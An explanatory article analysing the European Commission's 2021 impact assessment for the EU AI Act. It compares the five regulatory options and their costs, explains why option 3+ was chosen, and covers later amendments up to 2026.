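# The policy options in the EU AI Act's impact assessment and why the Commission chose a risk-based horizontal law

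## What was the Commission trying to decide?

The European Commission published its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a staff report numbered SWD(2021) 84, on 21 April 2021 together with the draft law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws that the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) then amend and adopt. Its staff compared five ways of regulating artificial intelligence, from a voluntary quality label to binding rules for every AI system. They recommended option 3+, a single law with binding rules for high-risk AI and voluntary codes of conduct for other AI. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission still describes its purpose as promoting innovation and the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

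An impact assessment sets out a problem, compares possible responses and names a preferred one before the Commission proposes a law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), an internal body that reviews such drafts, let this one proceed only at the second attempt. The finished report informs the commissioners' political choice, but they can pick a different option, and Parliament and the Council can rewrite their proposal. The Commission makes a similar reservation at the start of the process in an inception impact assessment, a short notice of the options under study. In the notice for its later rules on AI liability, the European Commission (2021) warned that the document "does not prejudge the final decision" on whether to act or how.

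### From ethics guidelines to a list of options

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. On 8 April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI". Orrick's *AI Update* (2020), a law firm newsletter, lists them as human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The guidelines had no legal force. Companies could check themselves against a list of questions. More than 350 organisations tried out the list before the group finalised it on 17 July 2020.

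The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) reported that, according to feedback on the guidelines, existing laws already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission concluded that Europe needed a clear regulatory framework in addition to the guidelines.

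Many of the later policy options had appeared even earlier, in a draft of the White Paper that leaked in mid-January 2020. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* lists among the draft's options a voluntary label, sectoral requirements for public administration and facial recognition, and mandatory rules for high-risk applications. *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020), a think-tank note on the leak, also lists the label first among the main options. The published White Paper leaned towards mandatory rules for high-risk applications. It proposed to treat an application as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use posed significant risks. CCIA (2020), an association of computer and communications companies, called this double test "thoughtful".

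The public consultation on the White Paper drew more than 1,250 contributions, according to Wahl's *Commission*, a news note in the journal eucrim. Of the respondents, 42.5% wanted to confine new rules to high-risk AI and 30.6% were sceptical of doing so. Because people chose whether to respond, these figures measure the opinion of interested parties, not of the European public. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) records that industry and public authorities favoured the limit, while citizens and civil society were more likely to oppose it.

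The Commission then published its inception impact assessment on 23 July 2020. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* reported four options, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications. EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020), a response from an American privacy group, gives a fuller list, with a zero option and three variants of binding law. The numbering changed before the final report, so the initial and final lists are easy to confuse.

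| Avenue in July 2020 | Where it went in April 2021 |
|---|---|
| 0: no change in EU policy | Baseline |
| 1: "soft law", with the EU encouraging self-regulation by industry | Baseline |
| 2: an EU law creating a voluntary label | Option 1 |
| 3a: binding rules for one category of AI, such as remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) | No exact successor; option 2, separate rules by sector or use, comes closest |
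| 3b: binding rules for high-risk AI | Option 3 |
| 3c: binding rules for all AI | Option 4 |
| 4: a combination of the above | Option 3+, one particular combination |

The biggest change concerns soft law, which was a separate option in July 2020. CCIA endorsed it. Keidanren, the Japanese business federation, thought it premature to define and regulate high-risk AI and preferred industry-led measures. Bitkom (2020), a German digital industry association, wanted soft law as the foundation, with binding rules added for high-risk AI. This is similar to option 3+, except that option 3+ puts more emphasis on the binding rules. In the final report, soft law is part of what would happen anyway. The EU would encourage industry to agree on a single set of principles, report on its own compliance and develop voluntary standards, but would not create a framework for any of this.

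The Commission had a reasonable case for treating voluntary AI principles as part of the future without a law, since companies and other organisations had already written a great many and would probably write more. EPIC went further and argued that the harms had flourished under self-regulation. The Commission itself objected that the people affected could not enforce such principles, that no outside body could check them, and that consumers would have to work out which promises applied to which product. But an active EU campaign for one set of principles is different from leaving companies to write their own. By merging the two, the Commission never showed how much the cheapest form of intervention could have achieved.

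Requests from other EU institutions already limited the staff's choice. In October 2020 the European Council, where national leaders meet, called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk, and Parliament recommended legislation. A final report recommending a purely voluntary scheme would have disappointed both.

### The six problems and the four objectives

The European Commission traced the six problems it identified to five traits of AI systems: opacity, complexity, a tendency to change while in use, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data. It argued that these traits create risks to safety and fundamental rights and make the law harder to enforce, and that these problems lead to legal uncertainty, mistrust and diverging national laws.

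Part of the safety problem is that AI can fail in new ways. A medical imaging device may misdiagnose patients who are unlike those in its training data, and stickers on a stop sign may make a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign. EU safety law covered software inside a physical product but, except for medical devices, it did not cover stand-alone software or AI-based services. It was also written for products that stay much the same after they are sold, whereas some AI systems keep learning.

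The Commission described risks to fundamental rights from manipulation, mass surveillance, discrimination, and decisions that people cannot challenge because they cannot find out how the decisions were made. Its examples included SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare abuse that a court found opaque and unduly intrusive into private life, and an algorithm for sorting visa applicants that the British Home Office dropped after allegations of discrimination by nationality. Commission staff conceded that the scale of these risks was hard to quantify, so this part of the case rests on examples, which show that such harms happen but not how often.

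The third problem was weak enforcement. An authority that suspected discrimination in hiring had to reconstruct how the employer reached its decision, but no rule required anyone to keep the necessary records of the AI system. Laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination also applied mainly after harm had occurred. They placed most duties on the user (the party that uses an AI system professionally) and often left out the provider (the party that develops or markets it), even though the provider may be best able to prevent the fault.

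For businesses, the same gaps meant legal uncertainty about who had to do what. In a survey of 9,640 European companies for the Commission, 69% named a "need for new laws or regulation" as an obstacle to adopting AI. That answer is ambiguous, since a company might want new rules or fear them. A German survey of 500 companies found both attitudes. In it, 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulation, and 54%, a figure given only in a footnote, thought that regulating AI inhibits innovation.

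The Commission was also concerned about mistrust. In its survey of companies, 65% considered a lack of trust among citizens an obstacle to adopting AI. The Commission inferred that mistrust would slow the adoption of AI and reduce Europe's growth. It cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add €2.7 trillion to European output by 2030 if Europe develops and distributes it. How much of that gain would be lost to mistrust is unknown.

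The sixth problem is that member states might each regulate AI differently. Malta had introduced voluntary certification, Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a five-level system of regulation, from no rules for innocuous systems to a ban on the most dangerous. Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were considering binding legislation. Nearly all of these measures were voluntary or still ideas, so the Commission was mostly predicting that national laws would diverge. That prediction mattered for the AI Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the single market. The Commission took the article to cover obstacles that had not yet arisen.

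This explains why the general objective is the proper functioning of the single market, through conditions for developing and using trustworthy AI. Under it come four specific objectives:

1. AI systems on the market should be safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights and Union values. (This answers the first two problems.)
2. Businesses should have enough legal certainty to invest and innovate.
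3. Authorities should be able to enforce the existing law on safety and fundamental rights effectively.
4. The EU should have a single market for lawful, safe and trustworthy AI, without fragmentation. (This takes in both mistrust and diverging national laws.)

The list refers to existing rights, so the aim was to make current law work on AI, not to grant people new entitlements. The fourth objective, a single market, is hard to achieve through voluntary commitments or separate rules for each sector, so those approaches were at a disadvantage on that objective from the start.

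### What would happen without a new law?

Commission staff scored each option against a baseline in which the EU passed no new law on AI. Under that baseline, the EU would still revise the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive, and the proposed Digital Services Act would require large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their algorithms. Existing law on data protection and discrimination would still apply. The Commission thought this insufficient because the revisions to the two directives concerned the safety of a whole product and were not meant to regulate AI as such. It expected rights violations and safety risks to grow as AI spread, and national politicians to pass separate laws under public pressure.

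The impact assessment also made an economic argument. Forecasts put the EU market for AI in 2025 at between €32 billion and €66 billion, but they assumed that nobody would resist the technology. Facial recognition was an example of how resistance could upset such forecasts. In March 2020 a market research firm predicted that the facial recognition market would grow by 14.5% a year until 2027. In June, after claims that the technology discriminated, IBM stopped developing and selling it, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to law enforcement.

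The episode shows that a public backlash can close part of a market within months, but it is a weaker argument for this particular law. Three American companies withdrew from a controversial product, and the Commission offered no evidence that binding requirements would have kept them selling or reassured the critics. A smaller example in the same passage supports the argument better. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI that reads CT scans for signs of COVID-19 because they were reluctant to use uncertified technology. But medical software already fell under EU product law, so we can learn little from this example about recruitment or credit scoring, where no comparable system existed.

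### How EU product law works

Options 3, 3+ and 4 all copy a method that the EU uses for goods. Before 1985, EU product laws spelled out the technical details themselves, as some laws on food and transport still do. Under the "New Approach", introduced in 1985, a law states only essential requirements and leaves the details to technical standards. In 2008 the EU added common rules on checking products and policing the market, known as the New Legislative Framework. More than 20 sectors now work this way, including toys, medical devices and radio equipment.

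Toy safety law, for example, requires that small parts must not choke a young child. European standards bodies then write a harmonised standard, which gives the exact size of a test cylinder that a loose part must not fit inside. A toy that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement, while a manufacturer who chooses another method has to prove that the toy meets it. Before selling the toy, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. For many products the manufacturer may do this alone, but for riskier ones an independent body has to take part. National market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

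The Commission had five requirements for AI in mind: good data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and security. They came from the White Paper and originally from the expert group's seven requirements. Environmental and social well-being was dropped as too vague for a legal act, and privacy was dropped because data protection law already covered it.

This model fits AI imperfectly. A test can settle whether a loose part fits into the cylinder, but whether a hiring system discriminates depends on who uses it, on whom and for what. The Commission wrote that compliance with fundamental rights must be judged in context. A check before sale also misses later changes to the system, which was one of the Commission's complaints about existing safety law. Any AI law based on this model would therefore need continued monitoring and a rule for when a changed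 system requires a new assessment.

### The five options

- Option 1 was an EU law creating a voluntary label for AI systems that meet requirements for trustworthiness.
- Option 2 was a sectoral approach, with separate rules for particular products or uses in new or revised laws.
- Option 3 was a horizontal instrument, meaning one law across all sectors, with binding requirements for AI systems that pose a high risk to safety or fundamental rights.
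- Option 3+ was the same law plus codes of conduct, sets of voluntary commitments that industry would write for other AI without a label or Commission approval.
- Option 4 was one law with binding requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk.

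## What would each of the five options have done?

The five options differ mainly in whom they bind. Options 1, 3 and 4 contain the same five requirements, such as good data and human oversight. Option 3+ keeps these requirements for high-risk AI and lets industry write lighter versions for other AI. Under option 2, each law could have its own version of the requirements.

Two example products help to compare the options. One is a CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants for an employer. The other is industrial maintenance software that predicts when a machine will wear out and isn't relied on for safety.

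The European Commission described each option by its legal form, the parties it binds, the checks it requires and the authorities in charge:

| Option | Legal form | Whom it binds | Checks before sale | Checks after sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU law creating a voluntary label | Providers that join | Self-assessment, plus a check by a national authority | National authorities for the label, in a light EU network |
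| 2 | Separate new or revised laws | Providers and users of the AI that each law names | Depends on each law | Authorities in each sector, with no common forum |
| 3 | One binding law | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Conformity assessment, by an outside body or the provider | National market surveillance authorities, coordinated by a European AI Board |
| 3+ | Option 3 plus codes of conduct | As option 3, plus companies that sign a code | As option 3, plus self-assessment under the code | As option 3; a false claim to follow a code is an unfair commercial practice |
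| 4 | One binding law | Providers and users of all AI | As option 3, for all AI | As option 3, for all AI |

### Option 1: a voluntary label

The labelling scheme would be voluntary, but its rules would bind providers that joined. A provider that wanted the "Trustworthy AI" label would register its commitment with a national authority, assess its own system against the five requirements, and set up procedures for managing quality and risk. The authority would check that the provider complied and keep monitoring the system after sale. It could suspend the label if the provider broke the rules, and fine the provider for serious or repeated misleading claims.

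The vendor of the CV-screening tool might join the labelling scheme to reassure employers. Employers would have no duties, because the European Commission thought it impractical to bind users of a system that someone else had chosen to label. The maintenance software could carry the label too, but the Commission expected providers of industrial applications to stay out because they gain little from public trust.

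The Commission said the five requirements were already normal practice for many diligent companies. These companies could earn the label at little extra cost, while a careless vendor could keep selling an unlabelled hiring tool under existing law.

### Option 2: separate laws for separate uses

Under option 2, the EU would regulate one kind of risky AI at a time, as it already does with drones and trading algorithms. For AI inside products, it would revise product safety laws. The European Commission listed 19 laws that might need revision, covering products from toys and lifts to cars and aircraft. For AI that mainly affects people's rights, each use would need its own law or new rules in an existing one. The Commission did not want to put the new rules into data protection law, which is meant to apply regardless of the technology.

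Recruitment was one of the uses the Commission expected to regulate in this way, and it cited a proposed New York City law on automated hiring tools as an example. Such a law could be tailored to hiring and bind employers as well as vendors. But until it passed, the CV-screening tool would face only existing law. If the vendor adapted the tool to select university applicants, a second law with a different definition of AI might apply. The maintenance software would face no new rules unless a revised machinery law covered it.

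Some of these weaknesses follow from how the Commission defined the option. It assumed no shared definition or requirements and no forum in which the authorities could cooperate. A sectoral approach can be coordinated, as a later change to the AI Act shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into machinery law, because the two laws might overlap. The Commission must now add AI requirements to machinery law that give a level of protection consistent with the Act. Option 3 already included a similar arrangement for cars and aircraft, whose safety laws would have to take its requirements into account when next amended. But the Commission did not assess a version of option 2 with common requirements.

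### Option 3: one law for high-risk AI

Option 3 depends on a way to identify high-risk systems, and the European Commission proposed two. AI that is a safety component of a product would count as high-risk if product law already required an outside body to assess that product. For all other AI, the law would list the high-risk uses.

The Commission drew up the list by applying ten criteria concerning the severity and probability of harm. They include how widely a system is used, whether it has already caused harm, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, how vulnerable they are relative to the user, whether the outcome is reversible, and whether existing law offers protection or a remedy. Staff began with 132 uses of AI from a draft technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and added suggestions from Parliament and the public consultation.

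The CV-screening tool scores badly on several criteria. Applicants usually cannot opt out, the employer has far more power than they do, and a rejected applicant may never learn what went wrong. A wrong prediction by the maintenance software mostly costs the factory money. These two cases are easy to judge, but the list of criteria has no weights or threshold, so borderline cases depend on judgement, and there is little representative evidence of harm to guide it. The Commission could amend the list later, after an impact assessment and a broad consultation.

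The Commission dropped the White Paper's test, which required both the sector and the use to be risky. Parliament wanted to keep a version of it, with sectors such as employment, healthcare and banking. The Commission replied that a broad sector is a poor guide to the risk of a particular use. Software that manages court documents is low-risk even though justice is a sensitive area, and dangerous uses can occur in sectors that seem harmless. The final law still keeps part of the old test. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, listed systems must pose a high risk, judged by severity and probability, and also fall within "specifically pre-defined areas".

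In the European Commission's White Paper consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new duties to high-risk AI and 30.6% doubted it. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51% were in favour and 21% against. A clear majority of large companies supported it, and so did academic and research institutions. More civil society organisations opposed it than supported it, and several warned that low-risk applications could become a loophole. Individual citizens made up 45% of the opponents, more than their share of all respondents. The companies that would have to comply therefore tended to want narrower duties than the people AI might harm.

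#### What high-risk status would mean

The vendor of the CV-screening tool would have to meet the five requirements, manage quality and risk, carry out a conformity assessment, register the tool in a public EU database, and report incidents and breaches of fundamental rights. The employer would have to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep basic records. No new duties would apply to the maintenance software.

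That last result depends on whether the software counts as a safety component, which was not always clear. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as performance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that schedules repairs to save money should therefore be exempt, but software that decides when to service a lift's brakes may not be.

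An outside body would check high-risk AI in products, as it already checks the products themselves. It would also check remote biometric identification in public places, unless the provider followed harmonised standards. Most other providers would check their own systems, so the CV-screening tool could go on sale without an outside check. The European Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that authorities could inspect systems later and order dangerous ones off the market. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted checks both before and after sale. Some 28% supported outside assessment of high-risk AI, against 21% for self-assessment. (Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.)

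Option 3 also covered AI that changes after sale. A provider could describe planned changes in its documentation and have them assessed in advance, but any other substantial change would require a new conformity assessment. The Commission took this idea partly from the US Food and Drug Administration's work on medical software. National authorities could also set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies unsure how to comply could test a product under supervision before selling it. Companies in a sandbox would get guidance but no exemption from the law.

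As with toys, harmonised standards would supply the technical details. The Commission assumed that many of them could be ready within three to four years, in time for the law to apply. The standards were late, which is partly why the European Union in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

### Prohibitions and transparency duties

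Options 2, 3, 3+ and 4 would all ban the same few practices. One is AI that manipulates people without their awareness, or exploits vulnerable groups such as children, in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Another is general social scoring, in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour in many areas of life and then treats them badly in an unrelated area. The options would also ban some uses of remote biometric identification in public places and require prior authorisation for the others, with limits on place, duration and who is on the watchlist.

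In the consultation, 28% of respondents wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places, and another 29.2% wanted specific EU rules or guidelines before anyone used it there. The European Commission rejected a full ban because it would stop the police from using the technology against, for example, an imminent terrorist threat. More than 60 non-governmental organisations also asked for bans on other uses, including predictive policing and AI that allocates social security benefits. The Commission answered that the new requirements would make such uses transparent and fair enough, and that AI might reduce human bias. Nobody had yet applied the requirements as binding law in 2021, so their effect was untested.

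For AI that is not high-risk, option 3 would have imposed only two duties. Providers or users would have to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot they might take for a human, and would have to label deep fakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) unless these served a legitimate purpose such as free expression. The transparency rules in the proposed law itself, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), also cover emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

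Labelling a fake intimate image does little for the person shown in it. The European Union has since amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate such images without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. A provider of a general image generator can comply by building in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

### Option 3+: codes of conduct instead of a label

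The industry codes of conduct in option 3+ would adapt the five requirements to AI that is not high-risk. They could also include aims that the Commission had left out of the binding rules, such as accessibility and environmental protection. A company would assess itself before announcing that it followed a code. The vendor of the maintenance software could choose whether to sign one. Nothing would change for the CV-screening tool, which would already be high-risk.

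The obvious alternative, combining option 3 with a voluntary label for low-risk AI, had plenty of support. In the consultation, 50.5% of respondents found such a label useful or very useful, and 34% disagreed. The Council asked for one in June 2020, ministries from 14 member states did the same in a joint paper, and Parliament also envisaged one.

The European Commission gave four reasons for choosing codes over a label. A label could be too complex and costly for small companies. Buyers might confuse it with the CE mark, which high-risk systems would carry to show that they meet EU law. Writing standards for a very large number of low-risk systems would take a long time. The consultation had also produced "mixed reactions".

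The risk of confusion is a good reason to reject the voluntary label, because two marks on AI products could lead buyers to think the voluntary one was equivalent to the mandatory one. The consultation gives little support for rejecting it, since supporters clearly outnumbered opponents. A code of conduct is cheaper than a label because companies have to do less to comply. Neither the Commission nor a national authority would approve the code, so a buyer would learn only that a company claims to follow rules written by its own industry.

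### Option 4: one law for all AI

Option 4 would extend the duties of option 3 to every AI system. The maintenance software would need the same kinds of documentation, human oversight and conformity assessment as the CV-screening tool. The EU would not have to draw up a list of high-risk uses or argue over borderline cases, and no dangerous use would go unregulated because it was missing from the list. But the law would treat a system that can deprive someone of a job the same as one that can only waste a factory's spare part.

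### Rejected ideas that came back

Commission staff also chose between sub-options. They rejected a definition of AI tied to a particular technology, such as machine learning, because it might soon be out of date. They considered requiring conformity assessment only for AI that posed safety risks. For AI that posed risks to fundamental rights, providers would have had documentation duties and users would have had heavier risk management duties. Staff rejected this because existing law already required users to respect fundamental rights, and the gap was in the rules for providers. The final law includes two other ideas they rejected, both of which affect hiring tools.

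One was a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the user of a high-risk system works out beforehand whom it might harm and how. The European Commission thought this unnecessary because users would normally have to do a data protection impact assessment anyway. Parliament and the Council added it to the Act as Article 27. Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* limits the duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A city council that uses the CV-screening tool must do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer need not.

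The Commission was partly right about the overlap. Since the 2026 amendments, users may refer to their data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, wherever it already meets an obligation under Article 27. They must still cover whatever it leaves out.

In the other version, which the Commission rejected, the law would contain only general criteria, and each provider would use them to judge whether its own system was high-risk. The Commission admitted that this might catch dangerous uses missing from its list, but thought it would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them and raise their costs.

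The final law has a list and also lets providers take their own systems off it. Under *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
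- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documents. Unlike under the rejected idea, providers can use their judgement only to shorten the list, not to add uses that the Commission missed.

Few CV-screening tools will qualify for this exemption. A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, is always high-risk. *Employment Spotlight*, an analysis by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that this rule excludes a substantial proportion of AI tools for personnel management from the exemption, and that having a human make the final decision does not by itself change the classification. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for the law, treats a tool as high-risk when its rankings are a main input to shortlisting, even if recruiters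 can overrule it. Software that only finds duplicate applications might qualify for the exemption.

The Commission's worry about legal uncertainty was reasonable. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish drafts until 19 May, as Faegre Drinker (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on stopping providers from circumventing the rules.

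### General-purpose models

Under all five options, an AI system's treatment would have depended on its intended purpose. The European Commission wanted providers to certify each high-risk system for a specific purpose. Anyone who substantially changed that purpose would take over the provider's duties if the changed system was high-risk. None of the options contained rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, which other companies can build into products for many purposes.

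The vendor of the CV-screening tool might build it on another company's language model. Under option 3, the vendor would have to document the data and show that the tool is accurate, although the model's developer has much of the necessary information. The developer would have no duties, because its model is not intended specifically for hiring. Option 4 would have covered more finished products, but it would not have solved this problem, because its data and accuracy requirements also depend on a known purpose.

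The 2021 proposal covered only AI systems. Parliament and the Council later added rules for providers of general-purpose models, which appear in the text of the Act reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Intended purpose still largely determines which systems are high-risk, and *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls it "a decisive factor". As amended in 2026, the Act will also require the vendor and the model's developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

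## Why did option 3+ win, and how strong is the case?

Option 3+ won because the European Commission judged it almost as effective as regulating all AI, at a fraction of the cost. Commission staff compared each option with the baseline on four criteria:

- **Effectiveness:** how far would the option achieve each of the four specific objectives?
- **Efficiency:** how do its benefits compare with its costs?
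- **Coherence:** does it fit with other EU laws and policies?
- **Proportionality:** does it avoid going further than the objectives require?

The scale ran from 0 (no better than the baseline) through + (partially better) and ++ (better) to +++ (much better). The table below applies this scale to the Commission's written verdicts on effectiveness and gives the verdicts on the other criteria in words.

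| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 3+ | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Efficiency | Cost-effective | Cost-effective | Cost-effective | Cost-effective | Not cost-effective |
| Coherence | Partial | Partial | Full | Full | Full |
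| Proportionality | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Disproportionate |

Option 4's score for the single market is the least certain entry, because the Commission wrote that this option "only effectively achieves" the objective, a phrase that doesn't appear on the scale.

Option 3+ scores higher than option 3 only on the single market. The Commission argued that codes of conduct would let companies show that their low-risk AI is trustworthy, which would raise confidence and demand. It admitted that nobody knew how many companies would sign up. Yet it held the same uncertainty against option 1, even though a public authority would have checked that option's label. One possible defence is that a weaker signal is enough for less risky AI. That would justify allowing codes of conduct, but it gives little reason to expect them to raise the score for the whole single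 market by a grade.

The comparison with option 4, a law for all AI, matters more. Option 4 has ten pluses for effectiveness, against nine for option 3+ and eight for option 3. The Commission did not add up the scores, and the four objectives need not count equally. Still, option 4 did at least as well as option 3+ on effectiveness, so the case against it depends on efficiency and proportionality. The Commission also argued that heavy duties might stop companies from developing low-risk tools that protect people's rights, such as software that detects bias, but it still gave option 4 the top score for safety and rights.

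### What would compliance cost?

The Commission took its cost figures from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by outside contractors Renda, Arroyo and colleagues. They estimated the hours of work each requirement would take for an average AI system and multiplied them by an average wage in the information and communication sector.

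| Requirement | Cost per system | Does the headline estimate include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Yes |
| Provision of information | €3,627 | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | No, because companies should already do this to make the product work |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | No, because the user pays |

The first three items add up to €10,780. The European Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of this work anyway, which left an additional compliance cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It put this at roughly 4–5% of an assumed development cost of €170,000, although the division gives 3.5–4.1%.

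The Commission then scaled the figure up to the whole market. The highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025 was about €65 billion, and 4–5% of that is about €3 billion, which was the estimate for option 4. For option 3, the Commission assumed that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to €100–500 million.

Verification would add to the cost. An outside body would charge €3,000 to €7,500 to review the documentation of one system. Reviewing every AI system this way would cost €1 billion to €3 billion in total. Under option 3 most providers would check their own systems, so the Commission assumed that 5% of systems would need an outside review, at a total cost of about €100 million.

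Option 3 would cost up to €600 million, and option 4 between €4 billion and €6 billion. The binding part of option 3+ would cost the same as option 3. If every other provider signed a code as demanding as the law, compliance costs could in theory reach €3 billion, as under option 4, but companies would take on the extra cost voluntarily.

The headline figure covers only the provider's costs. It leaves out human oversight, which the Commission put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user that needs it, or about a tenth of a full-time job. If 100 employers bought the CV-screening tool and each needed that much oversight, they would spend a total of €500,000 to €800,000 a year, while the vendor would spend €6,000 to €7,000 once. The law would not cause all of this spending, because some employers would already have someone checking the rankings.

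Other omissions make the estimate too high for some companies. A provider that already documents its data well would pay less, and the Commission expected makers of high-risk AI to be more careful than average even without a law. A company that did none of the required work beforehand would pay all five costs, or €29,277, which is 17% of the assumed price of a system.

The Commission defined efficiency as a ratio of benefits to costs but never calculated one, because it had no figure for the benefits of each option. It cited an estimate by Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP by 2030, but that estimate compares a common framework with separate national ones, so it can't be used to choose between options 3, 3+ and 4. When the Commission called an option "cost-effective", it was judging whether the burden fell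 in sensible places.

### Disputes over the figures

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked Parliament to commission a substitute impact assessment. He objected in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* to the hourly wage of €32, which industry had called too low at workshops in 2020. At that wage, the estimated €10,780 pays for about 337 hours, or eight weeks of one person's work. AI developers and compliance lawyers usually cost more, and the estimate rises in proportion to the wage.

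Voss also doubted the estimated share of AI systems that would be high-risk. The supporting study assumed 10%, the middle of the Commission's range, but in a passage that Voss quotes, Renda and colleagues wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown". They added that it would depend on the legal definition and on how companies responded, since investors might move money out of high-risk AI. The Commission based its range only on the reasoning that high-risk status would be exceptional, and had no count of systems to support it.

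Voss suggested instead that up to 35% of the European economy could be affected. That figure is the total output of sectors that contain high-risk uses, so it also covers the many systems there that the law would not regulate. It is almost certainly too high as an estimate of the share of AI systems that are high-risk. But even if 35% of systems were high-risk, compliance would cost about €1 billion, twice the Commission's upper estimate and a third of the figure for option 4. Option 3 is cheaper than option 4 at any share below 100%. A higher share would weaken this cost argument less than it would weaken the Commission's claim that the vast majority of small companies would not be affected at all.

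The cost of quality management is a more serious gap. Every provider of high-risk AI would need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The European Commission counted the cost of auditing such a system, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day, but not the cost of building one. It presumed that companies needing an outside audit already had a system in place. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but the vendor of the CV-screening tool would also need one and might have to build it from scratch.

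Voss put the one-off cost at €400,000 or more and calculated that it would cut the profit of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. Most such companies are far smaller. The Commission puts their average value added (roughly, sales minus purchases) at €174,000 a year, so a typical one could not afford a cost of €400,000.

The supporting study shared part of this concern. According to the passages in Voss's request, Renda and colleagues warned that the upfront cost of full quality assurance "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market" for small companies. The Commission concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), but conceded a page later that support measures would not fully offset the costs and that some small companies might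 stay out of certain high-risk markets. The EU has since responded with the 2026 amendments, which require quality management to be proportionate to the provider's size and let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

### Did option 2 get a fair hearing?

The European Commission conceded that separate laws would probably protect people better than a horizontal one in the cases they covered, because lawmakers could tailor the duties to each use. It also thought option 2 would work well in health, which already had a developed system of regulation. But it objected that the approach would leave gaps, take too long and produce inconsistent rules.

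The objection about gaps is a good one. Without a specific law on AI in university admissions, applicants have only existing law to rely on. Option 3 can leave gaps too, since its list of high-risk uses may be incomplete. But the Commission could add a use to that list, within limits set in the law, without asking Parliament and the Council to pass a new act.

Delay has turned out to be a weaker argument against sectoral laws. The Commission expected legislators to act on each use only after concerns had emerged, and the number of laws involved made the timetable unclear. But the horizontal law was slow too, as its high-risk rules will first apply more than six and a half years after the April 2021 proposal. A few urgent sectoral laws, such as one on hiring, might have arrived sooner, though a full set probably would not have.

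The inconsistency arises largely because the Commission chose to define the option without coordination. The description of option 2 also changes between chapters. In one chapter, it covers "the full AI value chain", with duties for users where appropriate, but in the comparison the Commission rates it lower because it cannot spread duties across that chain.

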